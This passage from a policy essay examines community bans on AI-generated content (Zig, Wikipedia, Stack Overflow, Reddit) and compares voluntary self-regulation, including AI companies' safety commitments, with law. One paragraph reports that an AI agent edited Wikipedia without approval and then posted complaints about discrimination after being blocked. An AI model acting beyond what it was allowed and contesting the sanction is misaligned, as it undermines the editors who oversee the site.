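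Most projects gave several reasons for their bans, which makes the bans harder to overturn. In April 2024 the council that runs Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system, unanimously banned contributions made with the help of AI language tools. *AI policy approved* (Górny, 2024) quotes a clause that lets the council revisit the ban if someone makes the case for a tool without "copyright, ethical and quality concerns". The ethical concerns included wasted energy, the exploitation of workers, and spam, according to heise's *Gentoo Linux bans AI code*, so a model that wrote perfect code would remove only the concern about quality.

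Fourteen of the 42 projects also argued that people learn by contributing and that some of them go on to become maintainers. Better AI could strengthen this objection to AI use, because contributors would need to understand even less of what they submit. Better AI might also reduce the need for outside contributors. Five projects, including Ghostty, already exempt trusted maintainers from restrictions on AI. If maintainers can produce any change they want with AI, they have less reason to review a stranger's code. Some projects might then lift their bans on AI and accept very few outside contributions.

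### Zig's bet on people

Zig has one of the strictest AI policies of any project. Its *Code of Conduct* prohibits AI-generated code and prose, as well as using AI to correct spelling, translate a comment, brainstorm or find bugs. It also prohibits talking about using chatbots. An earlier version covered only issues, pull requests and comments, but the policy had become stricter by July 2026. It applies only in the project's official spaces, and anyone may start a Zig community with different rules.

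Cro, who works for the foundation that funds Zig, explains the project's AI ban in *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban* (2026). Cro says maintainers often spend more time helping a newcomer than it would take to write the change themselves, because they hope the newcomer will become a trusted contributor who stays for years. Someone who pastes in a chatbot's code learns less about the project and is therefore less likely to become one, even if the code works.

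Cro and Andrew Kelley, Zig's creator, moderate these spaces as part of their paid jobs. Some contributors have denied using AI, then revealed that they had by repeating a chatbot's mistakes in later discussion. Such discussions catch people who don't understand their own submissions, the people Zig most wants to keep out. Someone who used AI but understood the code thoroughly would probably go unnoticed, but would also do less harm to the project.

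Critics say Zig's ban is pointless because nobody can be sure whether AI wrote a piece of code. Cro replies that the ban is meant to help the project choose promising contributors. That is a good answer for code, but a weaker defence of the ban on using AI to correct spelling, since a talented programmer may write poor English. There seems to be no public count of the contributions Zig has rejected or the people it has removed under the policy.

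The ban has had a downside. Bun, a program for running JavaScript, was perhaps the best-known project written in Zig, and the AI company Anthropic bought it in December 2025. Bun's developers modified their own copy of the Zig compiler, which turns Zig code into a runnable program, so that it compiled Bun four times as fast. Willison (2026) reports that, because of the ban, they did not plan to offer the improvement to Zig. But a core Zig contributor said the project would have refused the change anyway, because it had implications for the language itself.

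The episode also shows how easy it is to leave an open source project. Bun's developers could take all of Zig's code and continue under their own rules, whereas an Amish family that leaves its community may lose its friends and livelihood. A project can exclude people from its community, but it can't stop them from using AI on a copy of its code.

The policy has not driven away every supporter who likes AI. Mitchell Hashimoto, who created Ghostty and uses AI heavily, pledged another $400,000 to Zig in June 2026. In *Pledging Another $400,000 to the Zig Software Foundation* (2026), he says that his opinions do not fully match the foundation's approach but that he respects its freedom to be different. Kelley has moved the project from GitHub to Codeberg, a smaller host, because of GitHub's repeated failures and what he saw as its misaligned incentives, according to InfoQ's *Andrew Kelley Interview*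 (2026).

### Wikipedia moves from advice to a ban

English Wikipedia tightened its rules on AI in stages. In August 2025 its editors agreed that administrators could delete some AI-generated pages immediately, without the usual week of discussion. This "speedy deletion" applies only when a page shows that nobody checked it, for example because it contains a chatbot's message to its user or cites sources that do not exist. *Machines in the Margins*, a September 2025 review, found that Wikipedia strongly advised against generating whole articles with AI but let editors use it to help write them in some circumstances.

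In November 2025 editors adopted a guideline against using AI to write new articles from scratch. The current rule followed in March 2026 and covers existing articles too. Editors may not use large language models to generate or rewrite article text, because such text often breaks Wikipedia's core policies. There are two exceptions:

- Editors may ask a model to suggest corrections to their own writing, provided that they check the changes and it adds no new content.
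- They may use a model to help translate an article.

The vote on the ban was 44 to 2, according to Notabilias' *The draft with nothing behind it* (2026). Those 46 voters are a tiny fraction of the people who edit the site, so the vote is weak evidence of how widely others accept the norm. Ukrainian Wikipedia adopted a similar ban in May, as InternetUA reported. That ban allows AI translation only if the editor knows both languages and checks the result carefully.

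The main argument for the ban is that AI invents sources, when readers should be able to check any claim on Wikipedia against a published one. Readers can see when a footnote is missing, but an invented one looks fine until someone tries to find the source. Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales said in June that newer models invented things less often but that the problem remained "very, very bad" (Kitson (2026), in *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*). He was happy for AI to alert editors to obscure news they might otherwise miss, but not for it to edit articles directly.

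That argument would be much weaker if AI stopped inventing facts and footnotes. Some supporters have a broader aim, which IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026) describes as protecting a "purely human-written corpus". Better models would not weaken the case for that aim, although the exception for translation already allows text that is not purely human-written.

### How editors look for AI text

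In December 2023 several editors noticed that some odd articles shared the same phrases, such as "stands as a testament". They founded WikiProject AI Cleanup, a group of volunteers who find and remove AI text that breaks the rules. One of the founders, Ellia Lebleu, is a doctoral student in AI. According to Le Fil IA's *Comment les éditeurs de Wikipédia font en sorte que l'encyclopédie reste rédigée* (2026), the stock phrases of 2023 were easy to spot, but by 2025 the clues were more structural, such as constantly listing things in threes. People write like that too, so volunteers look for several clues together.

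Wikipedia editors also look at how fast people post. Someone who posts five articles of several thousand words within five minutes almost certainly didn't write them by hand. The posting times are hard to explain away, but a rule-breaker can avoid leaving this evidence by waiting between posts.

A Wikipedia editor who suspects that a page contains AI-written text can add a warning tag and give a reason. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026) analyses these reasons as a record of what editors have learned to find suspicious. The number of tagged pages is not a reliable count of AI-written articles, because it leaves out AI text that no longer has the familiar signs and may include text that a person wrote.

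Wikipedia editors can block an account as well as delete its work. InternetUA reported that in 2026 they blocked an AI agent called TomWikiAssist for editing without approval, and that it then posted complaints about discrimination against AI. An agent whose username identifies it as one is much easier to catch than a person who pastes in a chatbot's paragraph.

### How much remains?

The available estimates are from before the ban. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites an analysis with the detector GPTZero suggesting that AI had generated over 5% of new English articles in August 2024. The detector was set to flag about 1% of articles written before ChatGPT, so perhaps four of the five percentage points reflect real AI use. The estimate covers only new articles, and most of English Wikipedia's roughly seven million articles are older than ChatGPT, although someone may have added AI text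 to them since.

Wiki Education, a non-profit organisation that helps university students write for Wikipedia, ran 3,078 articles that its students had created since 2022 through the AI detector Pangram, which flagged 178 of them, or about 6%. Only 7% of the flagged articles cited sources that did not exist, but more than two thirds failed a check of whether real sources supported the sentences citing them. Speedy deletion is much better suited to invented sources, because an administrator can find out in a minute that a book does not exist, while reading a real book to check a claim may take an hour.

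There seems to be no comparable estimate from after March 2026, so nobody can yet tell whether the ban has reduced AI text or only made editors better at hiding it.

### Stack Overflow and Reddit

Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, banned ChatGPT answers in December 2022, less than a week after the chatbot's release. The answers often looked right but were wrong, and they arrived faster than volunteers could check them. Volunteer moderators removed them and suspended people who kept posting them.

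In May 2023, the company that owns the site told moderators to stop removing most posts just because they suspected AI use, arguing that they were punishing too many innocent people. Early detectors did make many mistakes, but moderators complained that the company had left them almost no way to enforce the ban. Many went on strike on 5 June and stopped removing spam and other bad posts. They returned in August, after the company agreed to let them act on certain signs of AI use.

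The successful commons Ostrom studied needed a government that did not challenge their right to make rules. A website's owner has similar power over its community, and Stack Overflow's moderators kept their norm against AI-generated content only because the company needed their unpaid work. The site's help pages still banned such content in 2025. The ban protected the quality of the answers, but by then many programmers were asking a chatbot instead, and the number of new questions had fallen steeply.

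Large platforms often set AI rules centrally. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) found in *Governance of AI-Generated Content* that just over two thirds of 40 popular social media platforms had explicit rules on AI content in 2025. Reddit leaves many of these decisions to its communities, called subreddits. Mittal, Kasson and colleagues (2026) mention in *Follow the Rules (or Not)* that one subreddit, for people taking the opioid-addiction medicine Suboxone, encourages members to disclose AI use.

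Travis Lloyd and colleagues examined the rules of more than 300,000 subreddits and found that few mentioned AI, though the number that did had more than doubled in a year. Such rules were more common in large communities and in those about art or celebrities. *Machines in the Crowd?* cites an estimate that AI wrote about 2.5% of a sample of Reddit posts from January 2022 to July 2024. That period includes almost a year before ChatGPT's release, so the share was probably higher by July 2024. Moderators who spoke to Lloyd's team relied mostly on their own judgement to spot AI posts, and one said they had to be missing a lot.

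## Whether voluntary rules can stand in for regulation

A Reddit moderator can delete an AI-written post from one community, but the person who posted it can publish it in another. Deleting it is enough if the moderators only wanted to keep their own forum pleasant. Regulation has the harder task of protecting everyone, including people who belong to no group with rules about AI.

### The case for leaving it to communities

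In *Community Norms as Self-Regulation of Generative AI in Creative Industries*, Arif Khan, Hall and Hou (2024) compare generative AI with earlier automation in creative fields and conclude that communities should take the lead by regulating themselves.

*Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) makes a fuller case for a related kind of rule, the voluntary standards that companies, academics and civil society groups write together. It calls these standards a "second-best" solution. Ideal rules would be expert, democratically accountable, quick to adapt and cheap to enforce, but those aims conflict, so the paper compares private standards with regulation as it works in practice.

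The argument for community norms has similar premises: that communities know their own work, can revise their rules quickly, can differ from one another, and do not need the state to coerce anyone.

Communities that write their own rules tend to know their work better than a regulator would, but they may know little about how those rules affect others. Mueller and Yoo doubt that government agencies can match the expertise of the private sector, where a new PhD in AI can earn as much as $800,000 a year. ICML's organisers knew how reviewers worked, which helped them design a trap that an outside regulator might never have thought of. The rabbinical committee that oversees kosher phones also understood what its community wanted to avoid, but it still cut callers off from a suicide prevention hotline.

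Communities can act fast. The science fiction writers' association rewrote its Nebula rule within hours. By contrast, the European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT appeared, and the Act's labelling duties began to apply only in August 2026. But a community can also drop a rule as quickly as it tightened it. Some private rules are slow to change as well, such as the Hollywood writers' AI terms, which now have to last until 2030.

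Variety lets people choose rules that suit them, as ICML's reviewers did. Tech Policy Press' *Beyond Copyright* argues that norms can be tailored to different uses in ways that law cannot. Mueller and Yoo add that competition keeps rule-makers responsive. In the 1990s Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, became frustrated with how slowly one standards body worked and helped found another. Mueller and Yoo admit that companies could also move to whichever body has the weakest rules, but expect public backlash to discourage this. That seems optimistic when outsiders can't easily tell a strict standard from a weak one. Variety does little damage if a rule mainly affects the people who chose it, but Basel undermined the bans everywhere else by allowing the ribbon loom.

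The premise about coercion is the weakest, because a community's sanctions can hurt more than a fine. Someone facing a fine can usually see the evidence and appeal to a court, whereas a programmer on a public list of people who send AI slop may have no right to do either. Several of these norms also depend on the state, since courts enforce the Hollywood contracts and Israeli law now protects the kosher numbers.

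### Harm to people outside the group

Even a group that enforces its rules perfectly may have no reason to make the rule that outsiders need. Suppose a practice earns the group's members B in total and causes harm H, and a share m of that harm falls on the members themselves. Banning the practice benefits the group only if

m × H > B

Suppose, for illustration, that a use of AI earns a community's members $1 million and causes $5 million of harm, 10% of which falls on them. Their share of the harm is $500,000, so a ban would leave them worse off, although a government that counted everyone's losses would want one. Members with strong consciences may ban it anyway, as some open source projects have banned AI for ethical reasons, but the rule then depends on their goodwill.

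Castellón's irrigators did not have this problem, because water thieves stole from other irrigators. Cheating at chess likewise harms other players, and bad code burdens the maintainers who have to read it. But deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings or images of people, can harm people outside the community that makes them. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call in which fraudsters used deepfakes to pose as the firm's chief financial officer and other colleagues.

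No actors' union or artists' pledge could have stopped those fraudsters, because they belonged to no group that restricted AI and had no professional reputation to lose. The police also struggle to catch criminals who work from abroad, but a government can at least require banks and companies that sell voice-cloning software to take precautions.

Voluntary schemes can attract the wrong members, a problem economists call adverse selection. The people most likely to cause harm stay out of a demanding scheme, but they may be the keenest to join an undemanding one that looks good, because they have the most to gain from a better reputation. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists adverse selection among the main obstacles to self-regulation, along with moral hazard (members who join and then make no effort) and free riding (companies that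 benefit from the industry's better name without contributing).

Groups can also use their rules to keep out rivals and newcomers, as guilds did. An established publisher could call for proof of human authorship that a self-published author can't afford. Wong, in *Regulatory gaps and democratic oversight*, points out that the largest companies often lead self-regulation because they can spend the most on research and lobbying. Mueller and Yoo accept that an industry may gain control of the bodies that write its standards. They want the government to police anticompetitive conduct, so their alternative to regulation still depends on a regulator.

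### Responsible Care

The best measurements of a voluntary scheme meant to protect outsiders come from the chemical industry. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US trade body, created Responsible Care and required all its members to adopt it. The scheme contained more than 100 management practices, but companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress in an annual report signed by the chief executive.

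King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members of the scheme then polluted less. They used federal records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996, and weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they were. They estimated each plant's expected emissions from its size and type of product, and measured how far its actual emissions were above or below that estimate. They combined the results into a score for each company and compared members with non-members.

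Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. After the scheme began, members improved no faster than other companies, and in some analyses they appeared to improve more slowly. King and Lenox are cautious about the slower improvement because it was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for fixed differences between companies. Members may have appeared to pollute more partly because they reported their emissions more carefully.

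Total emissions across the industry, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the same period, so the association could have pointed to real progress among its members without having caused any of it. The same problem will arise with AI companies' safety records unless someone compares them with the records of companies that made no promises.

King and Lenox blame the lack of sanctions. The association had not expelled any member for failing to follow the scheme, and antitrust law limited the penalties that competitors could impose on one another. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". In the compliance condition, S was close to zero for a company that signed the report and did little else.

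The association may also have been protecting the industry's reputation rather than reducing its pollution. One chemical company's pollution hurt the others only by damaging that reputation. A trade association can improve a reputation by changing what people believe about the industry, which may be cheaper than cutting pollution. Nash compared the environmental codes of several trade associations and found that they appeared in industries that the public and government did not trust.

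Comparing members with non-members can mislead if the companies that join differ from those that don't. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger addressed this in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* by looking at the circumstances of a company's other plants. For example, local pressure on a plant in New Jersey might lead its owner to join Responsible Care, but it should not directly change emissions from the same owner's plant in Louisiana. Using this approach, they found that membership did not reduce pollution on average.

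The obvious remedy was to have outsiders check the members, and Responsible Care made certification by a third party compulsory from 2005. Two studies compared members' plants with other plants before and after the change. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, examined emissions, and Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, examined accidents:

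| Study | Plants | Years | What it tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | 3,606 | 1987–1996 | Membership and emissions | No faster improvement, possibly slower |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | 2,735 | 1988–2001 | Membership and emissions | No reduction on average |
| Vidovic and colleagues | 821 | 1996–2010 | Outside certification and emissions | No discernible effect |
| Li and colleagues | 1,136 | 1996–2010 | Outside certification and accidents | No significant effect |

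These results suggest that audits alone are unlikely to fix a weak scheme. One likely reason is that the original codes required companies to have certain procedures but did not limit pollution. An auditor could confirm that a company had a waste-reduction programme even if it produced as much waste as before. The studies could still have missed small improvements, particularly in accidents, which are rare.

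Andrew King has since been more hopeful. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, King cites a government report that credits this research with helping Responsible Care achieve its promise, but the two studies of certification give little support for that claim. King's list of what effective schemes share is more useful: pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, impartial checks, and a forum for revising the rules.

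The US nuclear industry faced all of this pressure and more. Its operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and the political scientist Joseph Rees judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute could pass its findings to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It did so twice, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. The institute also had few companies to watch, and they competed less than chemical makers did. Rees had no group of non-members to compare them with, so the evidence is weaker than for Responsible Care, but it suggests that self-regulation works better when an outside regulator can shut down a plant.

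### Promises by AI companies

The AI companies' voluntary commitments resemble Responsible Care more than they resemble a union rule or a church ban. They restrict developers, whereas the norms of writers, reviewers and the Amish restrict users. The few leading developers should be easier to monitor than millions of users, but they hold most of the evidence themselves and have far more money at stake. The two kinds of rule also address different problems, so a developer's safety test will not stop a student from cheating in an exam, and a novelist who gives up chatbots does nothing to keep a dangerous model from being stolen.

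In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight commitments to the White House, including outside testing and protection of their models' weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split these into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%, though Apple had signed only in July 2024. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

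A company that kept a promise without publishing evidence scored zero for it, so actual compliance may have been higher than the scores, especially on security, where secrecy can be sensible. Some of the companies with zeros also did little model development of their own. But the researchers relied on what companies wrote about themselves, and a company with a high score might have done the same things without the promise. The researchers criticise the White House for not creating a way to monitor the commitments.

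At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 companies each promised to publish a framework explaining when they would consider a model too dangerous to develop or release. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight had not done so, even though anyone can check this on the companies' websites.

The companies that did publish frameworks have kept changing them. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Developers' accounts of the revisions did not clearly identify 64% of the important changes, or 30% if vague mentions are counted as identifying them. The accounts were more likely to leave out a weakening (70%) than a strengthening (52%).

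An AI model did much of the first round of coding, and Zhu checked part of it by hand. Some of these changes may also have been sensible, since early frameworks contained guesses about models that did not exist yet. But others can't easily enforce a rule that its owner can relax without telling anyone. Several of these frameworks seem to be losing substance while remaining formally in force.

Six companies made the newest promises on 29 September 2026, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Microsoft and Amazon attended the event but did not sign, according to *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026).

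The accord had no dates at first. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to these deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
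- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls.
- By the same date, it will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review whether it is complying.

The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline to finish. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls are supposed to ensure that models do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways. That goal is closer to a measurable result than most of the Responsible Care codes were. But the companies are due to hire auditors a month before they have minimum standards to audit against, and those standards are internal. If each company writes its own, an auditor could approve weak controls because the company follows them perfectly.

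### Where law helps a norm

The law can enforce voluntary promises. The Authors Guild can sue over misuse of its trademark, and Mueller and Yoo note that the US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public, which could include falsely claiming to follow a standard. This modest use of state power raises S for liars without requiring anyone to join.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) offers some theoretical support for this approach. It mathematically models companies racing to develop AI. In the model, punishing every risky company sometimes made society worse off, because some risks were worth taking. Letting companies choose whether to make a binding safety pledge, and punishing only those who broke it, gave good results in every short-term race. This result depends on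 somebody detecting and punishing broken pledges, which Responsible Care lacked.

The threat of a law can also prompt a group to make its own rules. Mueller and Yoo think such threats are among the government's most effective tools, if it keeps watching and might really intervene. The biologists who met at Asilomar knew that Congress could act if they did not. But a group may do only enough to make the threat go away, which may be what happened with Responsible Care.

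A successful norm can eventually become law, as organic farming standards did. British enthusiasts founded the Soil Association in 1946 and published organic standards in 1967. In 1973 a group of Californian farmers began to certify one another. By the late 1980s the United States had many private and state standards, and shoppers could not be sure what "organic" meant. Much of the industry wanted a single definition, and Congress ordered one in 1990.

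The federal rules for organic food took a decade to write. The Department of Agriculture's first draft, in 1997, left open whether organic farmers could use genetic engineering, irradiation and sewage sludge. The department received more than 275,000 comments, most of them hostile, and ruled out all three. The final rules took full effect in October 2002. Private certifiers still do much of the inspecting, but the government accredits them and can fine anyone who misuses the word "organic".

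Wong warns that when governments turn an industry's own rules into law, they may also adopt the industry's priorities. With organic food, the farmers' private rules were stricter than the government's draft, and the public defended the farmers' rules. The private norm lost its independence, so by the measure of stability it ended, but the practices it required survived.

Legal backing did not end cheating either. Randy Constant, a Missouri farmer, sold about $140 million of grain as organic over several years, though most of it wasn't. In 2019 a court sentenced him to ten years in prison, a sanction no farmers' association could have imposed. Organic inspectors also have an advantage over anyone certifying books, because they can test soil and crops for banned chemicals and compare a farm's sales with what its fields could produce.

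AI companies' safety frameworks have started to follow the same path. Zhu explains that California now requires large developers to publish one and, within 30 days of any material change, to publish the new version with a justification. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to send each update to the EU's AI Office. Neither requires a list of everything that changed, so a company can justify a revision without making every weakened commitment easy to find.

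The EU has also gone further than the United States on labelling. Article 50 of its AI Act requires providers of AI generators to mark the output so that software can detect it. Businesses and other professional users who publish deepfakes must disclose that AI made them, although a discreet notice is enough for an obviously artistic work. They must also disclose AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. For a large company, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

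These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, but legislators agreed earlier in the year to give generators already on the market until 2 December to add the detectable mark. A novel will rarely count as informing the public on a matter of public interest, so a publisher can usually still sell an AI-written one in the EU without telling readers. A label such as Human Authored therefore gives readers information that the law usually doesn't require. The generator's mark will be of little help in checking that label if the author has retyped the text.
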